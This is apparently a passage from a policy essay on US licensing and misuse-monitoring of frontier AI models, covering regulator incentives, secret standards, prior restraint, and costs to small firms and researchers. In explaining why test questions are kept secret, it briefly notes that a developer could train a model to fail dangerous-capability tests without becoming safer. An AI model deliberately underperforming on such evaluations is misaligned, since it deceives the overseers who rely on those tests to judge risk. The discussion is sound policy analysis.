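A developer can improve its own logs, but it can't pass a law or hire inspectors for the government. Bitcoin applicants had the same problem, because no exchange could make Congress put the spot platforms under a federal market regulator.

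A regulator that can refuse approval because it can't monitor misuse has little reason to improve its monitoring. Officials get blamed when a product they approved does harm, but people who would have benefited from a rejected product seldom find out. Refusing is also cheaper than building a team that could investigate reports. Still, an attack does the same damage whether the developer or the regulator was unprepared, so refusal may be right for now, though it is hard to ensure that it ends.

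One remedy is to let companies pay, as drug companies have done since 1992 through fees toward the FDA's reviews. In return, the agency commits to target times for its decisions. Joseph Hoefer supports an industry-funded body for AI, similar to FINRA, in *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), but warns that its few members could come to control it. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while a body for frontier AI might start with a handful, and losing one of them could wreck its budget. He would therefore stop members from deciding whom the rules cover, and let a federal agency rewrite those rules.

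Deadlines are less helpful than they look because a regulator can meet them by refusing. The SEC did this with an exchange's proposal, which would have counted as approved if the SEC had not decided within 240 days of publishing it. A better rule would also make the regulator specify what is missing and who could supply it. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that might cause a sudden disaster, and it would reward companies for lobbying to keep the regulator understaffed.

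Under staged release, the number of users at launch depends on how many reports the regulator can follow up. If it can handle 50 a month, and the developer expects one report a month for every 20,000 users, the model could start with a million users. Hiring more investigators would raise the limit, so the developer would have a reason to fund them. *Radical Optionality* goes further and argues that governments should build strong institutions and secure access to information before they know which rules they will need.

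### Secret standards and official favours

The US government's framework for frontier models was still secret months after it was due. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives hypothetical examples of what officials could do under secret rules. They could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. The article concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects that outsiders can't tell whether it was.

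Monitoring can serve as a pretext for this kind of favouritism. No developer detects all misuse, so an official who dislikes a company can always find a gap in its logs and cite it as the reason to refuse approval. Peirce thought her colleagues were doing something similar when they asked about surveillance but were judging bitcoin itself.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction, let companies challenge it in court, and possibly keep a right to override it. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sought similar information in a June 2026 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence the Commerce Department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, what would restore access, how long that would take, and who would decide.

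In free-speech cases, US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and prove its case there. In 1988 the Court struck down a licensing law for newspaper racks because it gave a mayor unlimited discretion.

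A condition modelled on the SEC's would fail that test, because the SEC made the applicant prove its case. Whether the test applies to AI models is unsettled. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were a prior restraint, but the court agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before it did. The argument that licensing is a prior restraint is weaker for model weights, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas but nobody reads billions of weights. It is weaker still for a hosted model, where the government can say that it is regulating a service.

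The government has good reasons to keep some things secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to fail them without making it any safer. Tests of hacking ability may contain real, unfixed software flaws, and a detailed list of the government's worries would help attackers.

The standard itself does not need to be secret. A regulator could announce that it will restrict any model that takes over a well-defended company network in more than half of its attempts, while keeping the network's design secret. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, and the members of Congress offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. If a restriction expired after, say, 30 days unless a judge renewed it, the government could still act within hours but would have to show a judge its evidence to keep the restriction in place.

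### Small companies, researchers and foreigners

A monitoring team costs about the same whether a developer has many customers or few. If it costs $5 million a year, a company with 100 million users pays five cents per user, while one with 100,000 users pays $50 per user. The small company might have to close or sell itself to the large one. But without a common rule, developers have a commercial incentive to offer less monitoring than their rivals, because customers may prefer privacy (*Asymmetry by Design*, 2025).

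Regulating only what people do with models would not necessarily spare small firms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that rules on uses can be at least as onerous as rules on models. A rule on models puts most of the work on a few developers, while a rule on uses can fall on every hospital and shop that builds on a model.

Identity checks shut out people as well as companies. Willing's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (2026) reports that there are few such checks so far. If they became routine, a scientist at a large American university would pass easily, but a self-employed security researcher or a student from a country whose documents the company cannot verify might not. A dissident with valid papers might not want to show them, since someone could later steal the record or obtain it with a warrant. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) argues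 that legislatures can constitutionally require user accounts and age checks, but a lawful requirement can still exclude people.

Tiered access reduces the harm because most people could use a model for ordinary tasks without proving who they are, and only those who wanted its most dangerous abilities would have to. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes that developers offer stronger models to users who opt in to closer monitoring, but it warns that even legitimate defenders may be unable to share logs containing customer data or trade secrets. Universities and professional bodies could vouch for people who lack the usual documents, and applicants should be able to appeal a refusal.

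Thresholds can protect small companies, as long as they depend on what a model can do. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model should not have to run a monitoring team, but the rules should still apply to a ten-person start-up if its model can build a working attack on a hospital.

### Where critics and defenders agree

Supporters of monitoring and critics of government control want several of the same limits:

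- **Narrow scope.** De Mello Barreto would search only for signs of catastrophic misuse, and Hoefer would regulate only developers whose models cross a defined threshold of capability or computing power.
- **Public rules.** Hoefer, the Center for American Progress and the four members of Congress all want companies to know how the government makes its decisions.
- **Outside review.** The Center for American Progress would use the courts, Hoefer a federal supervisor, and de Mello Barreto an independent board that checks whether monitoring has spread beyond its purpose.
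- **Expiry.** The Center for American Progress wants powers to restrict models to be temporary. Hoefer would end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress renewed it, and de Mello Barreto would delete the data after a fixed period.

Both sides could also accept a rule that gives regulators statistics but requires the government to get a warrant before reading a particular person's conversations. A regulator can learn how many accounts a developer flagged, how quickly it acted and how often it was wrong without seeing what anyone wrote. Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to insist on a warrant and to refuse overbroad demands to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt.
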